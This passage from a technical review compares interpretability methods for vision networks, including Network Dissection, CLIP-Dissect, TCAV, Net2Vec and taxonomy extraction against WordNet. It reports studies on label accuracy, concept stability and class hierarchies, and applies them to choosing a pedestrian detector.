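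The training task strongly affected which detectors a network learned. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's object photos, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several objects. Self-supervised networks, which are trained without human labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey photos, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Self-supervised training has improved greatly since 2017, so this last result is weak evidence about current backbones.

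Engineers who fine-tune a backbone on their own images should score its units against the concepts again afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

### Detectors and accuracy

The ranking by unique detectors closely follows the ranking by accuracy. In ordinary ImageNet tests of the period, AlexNet classified about 57% of images correctly, GoogLeNet 70%, VGG-16 72%, and DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152 77–78%. An engineer in 2017 who picked the most accurate backbone would also have had the most unique detectors. An engineer who picked by the ratio would have chosen VGG-16, which was about six percentage points less accurate.

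Five architectures that differ in depth, width and training details are weak evidence of a general link. Zhou and colleagues obtained more data points by using each network's last convolutional layer as input to a simple classifier on other image collections. Networks with more object detectors tended to give higher accuracy. However, the networks trained with labels and those trained without them formed two clusters, and the gap between these may account for much of the correlation. On some collections the best features came from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, which had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both the number of detected concepts and how well they suit the new task matter.

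### What the score misses

Network Dissection can match units only to concepts that Broden contains. A unit that responds to the corner of a room is left unmatched, and a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to be matched. The method also tests units one at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent together, which concept vectors can capture.

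The developers chose both the IoU cut-off and the activation threshold by hand. According to Bau and colleagues, moving the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. The cut-off can still reject good detectors. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows examples, though of directions rather than units, that often pick out a single concept despite an IoU below 0.04. The activation threshold affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, both of which match "brown" best when the threshold is looser than the top 0.5%.

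Applying the method to transformers requires a workaround. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) arranges a transformer's patch vectors into a grid to get an activation map, and reports that results varied a lot between ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. In the last layer of a classifier like ViT-B/16, only the class token affects the prediction, and it has no position in the image. A low score for a transformer may therefore reflect the workaround rather than the features.

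### Labels without pixel masks

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the labelled dataset with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar vectors. The method takes any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP rates how well each word fits each image. The method then runs the same images through the network under study and records the unit's average activation on each. It labels the unit with the word whose ratings across the images best match these activations, with a penalty for words that fit almost any image.

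CLIP-Dissect doesn't need people to outline concepts in images, and it can label five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng checked its accuracy on the output units of a scene classifier, where the right label is the name of the class. With Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect got 58% exactly right and Network Dissection 44%, so CLIP-Dissect's advantage on this test doesn't come from a larger vocabulary. For 500 randomly chosen units, its descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

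Without masks, CLIP-Dissect loses information about where in the image a unit responded, because it averages the activation over the whole image. If every pedestrian in the probing images stands on a zebra crossing, a unit for crossings and a unit for pedestrians produce nearly the same pattern, and either could get either label. Pixel masks can separate the two, which matters to an engineer looking for this kind of shortcut.

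A word list can also lack the right word. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose concepts. An image generator draws five pictures of each proposal, the network processes them, and the language model is given the strength of the unit's response before making its next proposal. After ten rounds, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit, this process led from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

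### Are the labels right?

A label is most useful if it predicts both when a unit will be active and when it won't. Most human checks test only half of this, because the raters see only the images that activate the unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds to pets. All its top images show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score, even though the unit stays inactive for bears and flamingos. The human checks by Bau and colleagues and by Oikarinen and Weng have this weakness.

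The 2025 paper compares 18 measures for scoring a label and runs two tests on each. One test removes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other doubles the number of labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. Only five passed, including IoU and the correlation between activation and the presence of the concept. This supports Network Dissection's choice of measure but not its fixed threshold, since the researchers also found it hard to set one activation threshold that works well for all units.

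The tests also cast doubt on scores from generated images. LINE's main result is an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, for how reliably pictures of the labelled concept activate a unit more than other images do. Suppose a unit responds to all vehicles but is labelled "red bus". Pictures of red buses will activate it strongly, and the label will score close to 1, because the test includes no cars or vans that would show the label is too narrow. LINE also picks its labels by their effect on generated pictures, which gives it an advantage on a test of the same kind. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report correlations on images, but these are only 0.08 for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 0.03 for ViT-B/16. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also tests labels on generated images.

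A fairer test needs people to judge images across the unit's whole activation range. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made this affordable by choosing which images to show and correcting for careless raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. The study compared labels from five methods for 100 random units each from late layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of 0.21 on ResNet-50 and 0.24 on ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect came second overall, with 0.18 and 0.19, ahead of newer methods that use large language models. Network Dissection did too badly in an automatic pre-test to be included, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that ImageNet models distinguish.

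A correlation of 0.24 means that the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the figure somewhat, but one word also seems too little to describe many units. In the automatic pre-test, a version of Linear Explanations that describes units by ImageNet classes scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with about four. One would expect such an increase if many units are polysemantic.

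The study doesn't show which of the two architectures has clearer units. To combine the raters' answers, the researchers had to assume beforehand how likely each image was to show the concept. All five methods scored higher on ResNet-50 when the researchers assumed a 1% chance for every image, but three of the five, including the two best methods, scored higher on the transformer when they used estimates from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

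An engineer who relies on a few particular units can check their labels directly. The crowd-sourced test costs 72 cents for each pair of unit and label, or $72 for a hundred pairs. Labels are harder to check on scans and other specialist images, because crowd workers lack the knowledge to judge them and a general model may be unreliable too. For its case study on skin lesions, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a version of CLIP made for dermatology, and a hospital would presumably need dermatologists to check the resulting labels.

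## Finding concepts as directions in a layer

When no single unit matches a concept, the layer may still represent it across several units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) expect this in *Net2Vec* because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs to make sense of a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 units, so it could represent all the concepts in Broden only by combining units.

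Each combination of units corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space. Searching for directions makes CNNs easier to compare with transformers, because the method doesn't depend on single units having a meaning.

### Outlining a concept with several units

Net2Vec uses the same labelled images as Network Dissection and nearly the same thresholds. At each position of the grid, a unit counts as on if its activation exceeds its threshold, and as off otherwise. Instead of looking for the single best unit, Net2Vec learns a weight for every unit and adds up the weights of those that are on:

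M(p) = σ(Σₖ wₖ Bₖ(p))

Here Bₖ(p) is 1 if unit k is on at position p and 0 if it is off. The function σ turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1, and the positions where M(p) exceeds 0.5 form the predicted region. The weights make up the concept vector.

Two units can together outline legs correctly even if neither is a leg detector. Suppose one unit responds to both legs and wheels, and the other only to wheels, with weights of 1 and −1.5. On a leg, the weighted sum is 1 and M is 0.73, so the leg falls inside the predicted region. On a wheel, both units are on, so the sum is −0.5 and M is 0.38, and the wheel falls outside.

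Training adjusts the weights until M is high on the concept's pixels and low on the other pixels of the same images. Most concepts cover only a small part of a picture, so the loss counts their pixels more heavily. If legs cover 3% of the pixels on average, a leg pixel counts 0.97 and any other pixel 0.03. Without this correction, a vector that marked no pixels would still have a low loss.

Fong and Vedaldi measured the vectors' IoU on images they had not used for training. In an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the learned combinations did better on average than the best single units, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high. To see how many units a concept needs, they kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained. The IoU peaked at 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many units also contributed to several concepts,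 so an engineer can inspect the 8 units behind a leg vector but should not expect each of them to represent "leg". Newer work, such as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), uses a 16-unit version as a baseline.

### Learning a direction from example images

Net2Vec's segmentation vectors need training images with outlined concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, need only a set of images that show the concept and a set that don't. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), runs both sets through the network, records the activations f(x) of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart:

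image x shows the concept if v · f(x) + b > 0

The weights v form the concept vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the images that show the concept. In some cases 30 example images were enough to find this vector.

A linear classifier's high score on its training images is little evidence that a layer encodes a concept. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 100,352 values per image. With that many weights, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of a few hundred images, even if the sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore test the classifier on held-out images. A high held-out score means that the layer contains information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. A low score is weaker evidence that the layer lacks this information, because there may be too few examples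 or the layer may encode the concept in a form that no weighted sum captures.

Kim and colleagues compared these scores across layers. Colours were easy to read out throughout the network, while the scores for objects and people rose in later layers. The score applies only to the concept that the engineer chose, so a layer can have a high-scoring vector for legs and still contain many features that nobody understands.

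### Does the network use the concept?

A linear classifier can read out information that the rest of the network ignores. To test whether a prediction depends on the concept, TCAV calculates how the score h of a class would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h contains the effect of each activation on the class score. If S(x) is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the score for image x. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

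In a made-up example, a pedestrian detector has one unit for legs and one for the stripes of a zebra crossing. Its pedestrian score is twice the stripe activation, so the gradient is (0, 2). A clean leg vector is (1, 0), and its dot product with the gradient is S = 0, because the detector doesn't use legs even though they are perfectly readable in this layer. If all the example photos of legs show people on crossings, and the negative examples show neither legs nor crossings, the classifier may instead learn the vector (0.7, 0.7). This gives S = 1.4 on every image and a TCAV score of 1, so the engineer would conclude that the detector relies on legs when it relies on stripes. Adding photos of empty crossings to the negative examples corrects the vector.

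Kim and colleagues guard against a different error, a meaningless vector. They retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in photos of zebras. The test would not catch the mistake about the crossing, because the stripes are in the positive examples every time.

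Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether TCAV identifies what a network uses. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. When they removed the captions, all four networks still recognised cabs well, so the networks must have relied on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, how much they relied on the picture varied with the training data. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the caption or the picture mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

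The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1. A more direct test is to remove the concept and measure how much accuracy falls. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, subtracted increasing amounts of a concept's direction from the activations of several layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. Such a test shows that a direction affects the output, but not that people have named it correctly.

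### How stable the vectors are

Training the classifier again, with other examples or other starting weights, gives a somewhat different vector. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured how much this matters. They trained each vector 15 times and multiplied two averages:

stability = mean F1 × mean cosine similarity

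F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on held-out images, measures how well a vector separates its concept from the other concepts tested. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The study tested the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso" in three detectors trained on COCO, and "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots" in three ImageNet classifiers. For each concept it used 80 images for training and 20 for testing. The vectors had either one weight for every value in the layer, as in TCAV, or one weight per channel after averaging over the grid.

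| Network (backbone) | Best stability, one weight per channel | Best stability, one weight per value |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s (DarkNet) | 0.915, layer 6 of 10 | 0.626, layer 8 |
| SSD (VGG) | 0.909, layer 6 of 10 | 0.712, layer 10 |
| Faster R-CNN (MobileNetV3) | 0.882, layer 9 of 10 | 0.647, layer 10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.900, layer 5 of 7 | 0.689, layer 4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.885, layer 6 of 7 | 0.816, layer 6 |
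| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 0.876, layer 6 of 7 | 0.752, layer 6 |

The type of vector affected stability far more than the architecture did. In the sixth tested layer of YOLOv5s, pairs of vectors with one weight per channel had an average cosine similarity of 0.955, or an angle of about 17 degrees. With one weight per value, the average similarity was 0.617, or about 52 degrees, so two engineers could get quite different "leg" directions from the same layer. Vectors with one weight per grid position and none for channels were the least stable in every network, which fits the idea that channels encode the concepts. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend one weight per channel as the default, and at least 60 training images per concept for high stability in most cases.

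Stability doesn't seem to correlate with accuracy. SqueezeNet classifies about 58% of ImageNet photos correctly and ResNet-50 at least 76%, but their best stability scores are close, at 0.876 and 0.900. This is weak evidence about the general relationship because it comes from only three classifiers and three simple patterns.

The detector results also come from an easy test. Mikriukov and colleagues cut patches of legs, heads and torsos out of photos and pasted them onto random noise, so they didn't test whether the vectors could distinguish legs from similar-looking objects such as lamp posts. They also used an algorithm to find the patches from the activations of YOLOv5s, which may have given that detector an advantage.

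A stable vector can still give unstable values of S(x) if the gradient changes erratically with the image. To check this, Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with an average over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, in ResNet-50 and YOLOv5s. The two gradients gave S(x) the same sign in at least 90% of cases at every layer. The size of S(x) changed by up to 31% in the first ResNet layer tested but by less than 1% in the last. They recommend the averaged gradient for early layers.

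In that last layer, 500 images and three concepts gave 1,500 values, of which 500 were positive and 1,000 negative. The counts would be the same if one concept had a positive effect on every image and the other two had a negative effect on every image. The gradient hardly varies between images so close to the output, and a TCAV score of 0 or 1 may be weak evidence of how important a concept is.

### Comparing the concepts of two networks

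Two networks with equally stable vectors may still have learned different things. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, compares the same three detectors in two ways.

One method needs no labels. An algorithm finds the most common activation patterns in a layer of each network and turns each pattern into a mask on every test image. The similarity of two patterns is the average intersection over union (IoU) of their masks. On photos of celebrities' faces, five patterns matched one to one across suitable layers of all three detectors: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. Between YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, the average IoU ranged from 0.49 for the lower face to 0.82 for the background. On the more varied COCO photos, the patterns for legs, heads and background had counterparts, but some of the others had no counterpart or made no sense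 to people.

These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count as part of the mask. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the overlap between the YOLOv5s and SSD patterns from 0.61 to 0.06 for the background and from 0.69 to 0.40 for the upper face.

The other comparison starts from labelled concepts. For each network, it measures how closely the activations of 200 test images align with the leg vector, then correlates the two sets of values. The correlation is high if the images that align more closely with the leg vector in one network also do so in the other. Averaged over the concepts, the correlation depended mainly on relative depth, so a layer halfway through one network resembled a layer halfway through another even if the networks had different numbers of layers. MobileNetV3 was an exception, with similar information both near its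 start and in its middle. All three detectors are CNNs trained on COCO, so the shared training data may explain part of the similarity, and the result may not hold for transformers.

The Mikriukov group suggests that such comparisons could help developers choose interpretable architectures. Developers would also need to test quality, because two detectors that both mistake crossings for pedestrians would also look very similar.

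Kowal and colleagues studied concepts in three CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNetV3) and two transformers (ViT-B and MViT). Their method groups image regions with similar activations into concepts, without labels, and then uses a version of TCAV to estimate how strongly each concept contributes to concepts in later layers. In all five models, the number of concepts fell to about two per class in the last layer, typically the object and its background. In the CNNs, each concept depended on fewer earlier concepts as depth increased, whereas in the transformers this number stayed about the same until the last layer. The transformers also varied more in how strongly they weighted the final concepts. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this may explain the transformers' higher accuracy, but they didn't test it.

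For the class "tow truck", over half of the concepts in ResNet-50's late layers concerned the background, compared with only one in MViT's. If this held for more classes, it would matter to anyone worried about shortcuts. The method can also trace individual errors. When ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, it had represented the wheel and handlebars as parts of a tricycle, but the background and the collapsible hood as parts of a rickshaw, from the second of four layers onwards. Analysing four layers took 15 minutes on average, and analysing all layers took 36 hours.

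In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) look for concepts that one network has and another lacks. They extract ten concepts per class from one network, then train a linear model to predict the strength of each concept from the other network's activations. A high correlation between predicted and actual strength means that the second network also contains the concept in a form a linear model can read. They use a separate score to estimate how much each concept contributes to the first network's decisions.

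They tried the method on two ResNet-18s trained to recognise birds. In the first network's training photos, a small pink square often marked a particular species of duck, while in the second's it appeared at random. Both networks were right about 34% of the time, but the similarity for the first network's pink-square concept was close to zero. The comparison therefore exposed a shortcut that could not be seen in the accuracy figures.

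In ordinary ImageNet networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. When Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, poor predictions changed the network's decisions only if the concept was important. A few concepts were important to one network and hard to find in the other. ResNet-50 had one for hands lifting a barbell, while the features of ViT-S, a transformer of similar accuracy, seemed to capture weights and gym equipment in general. ViT-S might still have the barbell concept in another layer.

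### Two detectors and one leg concept

Suppose an engineer has to choose between the SSD with its VGG backbone and the Faster R-CNN with MobileNetV3, and the safety case includes the claim that the detector recognises half-hidden people by their legs. The engineer first has to choose which layers to compare. For vectors with one weight per channel, Mikriukov and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.888 for SSD and 0.550 for Faster R-CNN at the fourth of ten evenly spaced layers, and 0.962 and 0.946 at each detector's best layer. Comparing the detectors at the same relative depth would have made Faster R-CNN look much worse than it is. It is safer to search all the layers of each detector, pick the best one on one set of images and report its score on another, because the best of ten scores is partly luck.

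A gap of 0.016 is too small to decide anything. With 20 test images of legs, missing one lowers F1 from 1 to 0.97. The published figures also combine legs with heads and torsos, so the engineer would need to train and test leg vectors separately.

The negative examples determine what the score means. If they are random photos, a vector for "person" or "pavement" might pass as a leg vector. Kim and colleagues often train a concept against related ones instead, such as stripes against dots and meshes. For legs, useful negatives include torsos, lamp posts, table legs and empty crossings. In Net2Vec, the negatives are the other pixels in images that contain the concept. The IoU covers only those images, so false alarms on streets without people don't lower the score. Both detectors need the same positive and negative images, or the comparison will partly measure the difference between the image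 sets.

Small legs are harder to represent and score than large ones. If a layer's grid cells are 32 pixels apart and the predicted mask consists of whole cells, a distant leg of 10 × 30 pixels can reach an IoU of at most 300/1,024 = 0.29, even if the network locates it perfectly. A backbone with a finer grid would score higher even if its concept were no clearer. When a layer is averaged over its grid, a leg that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid contributes only 1/49 of the average. Mikriukov and colleagues took their patches from people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, while a 40 × 100 pixel box around a pedestrian covers only 4,000. The engineer should therefore score near and distant pedestrians separately. Scores can be much lower when predicted masks are compared with outlines in real photos, as Schwalbe and colleagues found for legs in Mask R-CNN.

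If both detectors have a stable leg vector, the engineer can test whether they use it by calculating S(x) for the score of each predicted pedestrian box. For a pedestrian the detector missed, Mikriukov and colleagues use the box that best overlaps the person from the raw predictions, before the detector discards weak ones. The engineer can also subtract the leg direction from the activations, count how many half-hidden pedestrians each detector stops detecting, and compare that with the number lost when subtracting random directions of the same length. Repeating this with several retrained vectors shows whether the result depends on one particular vector.

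Suppose that subtracting the leg vector makes SSD miss many half-hidden pedestrians, but makes Faster R-CNN miss hardly any more than subtracting random directions does. The leg vector then supports the safety claim for SSD, provided that subtracting it doesn't also remove overlapping concepts such as "person". Faster R-CNN may rely on heads, the surroundings, or a representation of legs in another layer. It could still be the better detector, but the engineer would need other evidence that it will find a pedestrian when only her legs are visible.

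## Comparing a network's class hierarchy with a reference taxonomy

A concept vector covers one concept at a time, and only concepts that the engineer thought to test. Another approach starts from the classes a network predicts, because people already roughly agree on how these relate. A German shepherd is a dog, a dog is an animal, and neither is a vehicle. An ordinary classifier's labels don't teach it these relationships, since training treats "poodle" and "fire engine" as equally wrong answers for a photo of a German shepherd. The classifier may still learn to respond similarly to similar classes.

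In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023) compare CNNs by extracting a class hierarchy from each trained network and measuring how closely it matches WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific. They call the resulting F-score semantic adequacy and propose using it to help choose between networks.

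### From activations to a class tree

The extraction has four steps.

1. Run test images through the network and record one activation per unit and image, averaging over the grid for convolutional channels. Each unit, including the output for each class, becomes a node in a co-activation graph. An edge joins two nodes if their activations have a Spearman correlation above 0.3. This correlation compares rankings, so it is high when the images that activate one unit most also activate the other most.
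2. Turn each node into a vector, so that nodes with similar connections get similar vectors. Horta and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for this, Node2Vec and FastRP.
3. Start with every vector in its own cluster and keep merging the two closest clusters until only one is left (agglomerative clustering). The merges form a tree.
4. Match the clusters to WordNet types such as "dog" or "mammal". The fit between a cluster C and a type t is

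F(C, t) = 2N(C, t) / (N(C) + N(t))

Here N(C) is the number of classes in the cluster, N(t) is the number of classes of type t, and N(C, t) is the number of classes of type t in the cluster. If a cluster of 10 classes contains 8 of the 12 dog breeds in a dataset, its fit with "dog" is 16/22 = 0.73. The method pairs clusters and types one to one to maximize the total fit, and drops any that remain unpaired.

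### Direct and transitive scores

Suppose the extracted taxonomy contains the link "a German shepherd is a dog". WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. Direct evaluation accepts only links from a type to its immediate parent, so it counts this link as an error. Transitive evaluation accepts links to any ancestor, so it counts the link as correct. Both use the same formula, where R is the set of links in the reference and E the set of extracted links:

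F = 2|R ∩ E| / (|R| + |E|)

An invented dataset with four classes (German shepherd, poodle, tabby and car) shows how the scores behave. In the reference taxonomy, a German shepherd is a shepherd dog, shepherd dogs and poodles are dogs, dogs and tabbies are animals, and animals and cars are entities.

Network A merges the German shepherd with the poodle, then adds the tabby, then the car. The order is right, but the merges produce only seven clusters for eight types. The cluster that holds only the German shepherd fits both "German shepherd" and "shepherd dog" perfectly. If that cluster is labelled "German shepherd", "shepherd dog" is left without a cluster and the German shepherd attaches directly to "dog".

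Network B merges the poodle with the tabby before adding the German shepherd. Labeling the pair "dog" and all three "animal" gives a total fit of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Swapping the labels gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the method chooses the swapped labels, and the extracted taxonomy wrongly places "animal" under "dog".

| | Reference links | Extracted links | Links in both | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, direct | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.77 |
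| Network A, transitive | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Network B, direct | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Network B, transitive | 16 | 12 | 10 | 0.71 |

Network A scores below 1 even though it grouped the classes perfectly. One early merge in the wrong place more than halves network B's direct score, partly because of how the method assigns labels.

### Results for VGG and ResNet

Horta and colleagues tested VGG-16, ordinary ResNets and hierarchy-aware ResNets. The hierarchy-aware ResNets have extra branches along the network that learn to predict broader groups of classes during training. They adapt a design that Alsallakh and colleagues developed for AlexNet. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making Better Mistakes* that the branches in the AlexNet design are used only for training and the final network is an unmodified AlexNet.

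The table gives the best F-scores with Node2Vec. The ResNets have 152 layers for ImageNet and 18 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photos in 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-100, transitive | CIFAR-100, direct | ImageNet, transitive | ImageNet, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
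| Hierarchy-aware ResNet | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

All the trained networks scored higher than the untrained one, so the extracted hierarchies reflect something learned. On ImageNet, the transitive score is better evidence of this than the direct score, because random weights already give a direct score of 0.22.

The differences between architectures are less certain. Each figure is the best result from many clustering settings, and the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-152 depends on the algorithm. With FastRP, the best transitive score on ImageNet was 0.41 for both networks and 0.43 for the hierarchy-aware network.

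Horta and colleagues also ran t-tests on the scores from all settings, after removing unusually low ones. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 differed significantly from VGG-16 on both scores. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 did not differ significantly on either. The hierarchy-aware networks differed significantly from both alternatives on transitive scores, but only some of the differences on direct scores were significant. On ImageNet, for example, the hierarchy-aware network differed significantly from ResNet-152 but not from VGG-16.

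These tests count each combination of settings as a separate observation, although every combination analyses the same trained network. A significant result therefore means that a difference is consistent across clustering methods. The difference might disappear if the networks were retrained, and Horta and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They suggest that depth may affect semantic adequacy, which would fit the higher detector counts that Zhou and colleagues found in deeper networks. But VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed significantly despite being almost equally deep, while VGG-16 and ResNet-152 did not, even though ResNet-152 is more than nine times as deep. Some other difference between the VGG and ResNet designs, or in how they were trained, seems at least as likely to explain the results.

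### Does a closer match make a network more transparent?

Horta and colleagues claim that higher semantic adequacy implies better transparency, regardless of accuracy, because people can interpret the network's behaviour through concepts they accept. They didn't test this claim with people. They also don't report accuracy for any network, so an engineer can't tell from the paper whether the hierarchy-aware ResNets' better scores came with a gain or loss in accuracy.

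The score depends on which classes a network groups together, not why. A network that groups sharks with rays because photos of both are mostly blue gets the same credit as one that responds to their fins and gills. An engineer looking for shortcuts would want to tell the two apart. The hierarchy-aware networks also have an advantage, because their training labels include broader groups of classes. If those groups came from WordNet or something close to it, the test partly measures whether the networks learned the groups in their training labels.

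WordNet is a reasonable but imperfect reference for visual similarity. Bertinetto and colleagues trained classifiers to respect a class hierarchy and found that they did far worse with randomly shuffled hierarchies than with real ones, so real taxonomies must reflect some of the visual similarity that networks can detect. But WordNet sorts things by meaning, so a network that groups mushrooms with corals because they look alike would score lower against it.

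Similarity for safety purposes also differs from taxonomic similarity. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) gives the example of a trail camera that watches for wildlife. Mistaking a house cat for a jaguar is worse than mistaking it for a dog, although the cat is more closely related to the jaguar. Similarly, WordNet classes a pram as a wheeled vehicle, like a lorry, but a car should treat it much like a pedestrian. An engineer who wants to use semantic adequacy in a safety case would do better to write a small taxonomy for the task and score the candidate networks against that.

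### Similarity depth and predictable errors

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, compare CNNs and transformers with WordNet using a method that needs no images. A classifier's last layer has one list of weights per class, which they treat as the network's template for that class. They calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of templates and keep only the strongest links that connect the classes without loops, either across all classes or within clusters. For each link, they find the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes and count its level, starting from "entity" at level 1. The average level is the network's similarity depth.

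Eight networks were trained on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Without clustering, similarity depth ranged from 7.08 for MaxViT, a hybrid of CNN and transformer, to 7.64 for ViT-B. The Swin transformer scored 7.58 and the five CNNs scored between 7.13 and 7.62, so there was no clear divide between transformers and CNNs. Links based on WordNet's own similarity measures gave about 8.5. The ranking of the networks also depends on the analysis. With one clustering method, ViT-B fell from first to fourth and EfficientNetV2, a CNN, came first.

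WordNet's uneven levels make the measure hard to interpret, because a network can get a higher score for a worse match. "Golden retriever" is at level 18, "garbage truck" at 12 and "coral reef" at 8. A link between a golden retriever and a whale scores 11 because both are placental mammals, while a link between a garbage truck and a car scores only 10 because both are motor vehicles.

Filus and colleagues then asked whether networks confuse the classes whose templates are similar. They built a second set of links from each network's errors and measured how many links the two sets shared. Networks with greater similarity depth tended to have more overlap, so their errors were easier to predict from the weights. This result comes from eight networks, and the paper gives no accuracy figures, so differences in accuracy could explain both the similarity depth and the overlap. Similarity depth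 also rose quickly early in training and then declined. Filus and colleagues think it declined because the network loses natural similarities in fitting the training examples.

The links between individual classes may be more useful to an engineer than the average. EfficientNetV2 had similar templates for coral reefs and the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, probably because they often appear in the same photos. MaxViT linked robins with stages, perhaps because some instruments look like branches. An engineer could list the classes closest to "pedestrian" in each candidate network and collect test images of those classes first.

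### Why some confusions matter more than others

Accuracy counts all errors equally. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car's planning software still receives a person to avoid, although it may predict that she will move faster than she does. If the detector labels her as background, the software receives nothing and the car may not brake. *H²EDL* (2026), a paper on hierarchical classification, gives a medical example in which confusing two subtypes of mole is much less serious than calling a melanoma benign.

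A class hierarchy can express some of this. Lanus and colleagues give each link in the tree a weight, so that the weights from the top to any class add up to 1. They then compare the path to the true class with the path to the predicted class:

score = (shared weight − unshared weight + 2) / 3

Suppose "person" includes pedestrians and cyclists, "vehicle" includes cars, and every link has a weight of 0.5. A correct answer scores 1. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist scores (0.5 − 1 + 2)/3 = 0.5, and mistaking a pedestrian for a car scores (0 − 2 + 2)/3 = 0.

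Such a tree doesn't include background, because background isn't a kind of road user, so a detector could have a perfect class hierarchy and still miss pedestrians. Lanus and colleagues recommend giving all missed objects the same fixed score and raising the scores for wrong labels, so that a miss can score lower than any wrong label. Semantic adequacy has the same gap, since WordNet has no type for background.

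Researchers disagree on whether more accurate networks also make milder mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues measured severity as the height of the lowest WordNet category that contains both the true and the predicted class. Across well-known ImageNet networks up to 2019, the number of mistakes fell sharply but their severity hardly changed. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) examined 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and found that the share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose. They grouped classes by whether an untrained person might confuse them, which may explain part of the disagreement. Among recent models of similar accuracy, CNNs and transformers differed only slightly.

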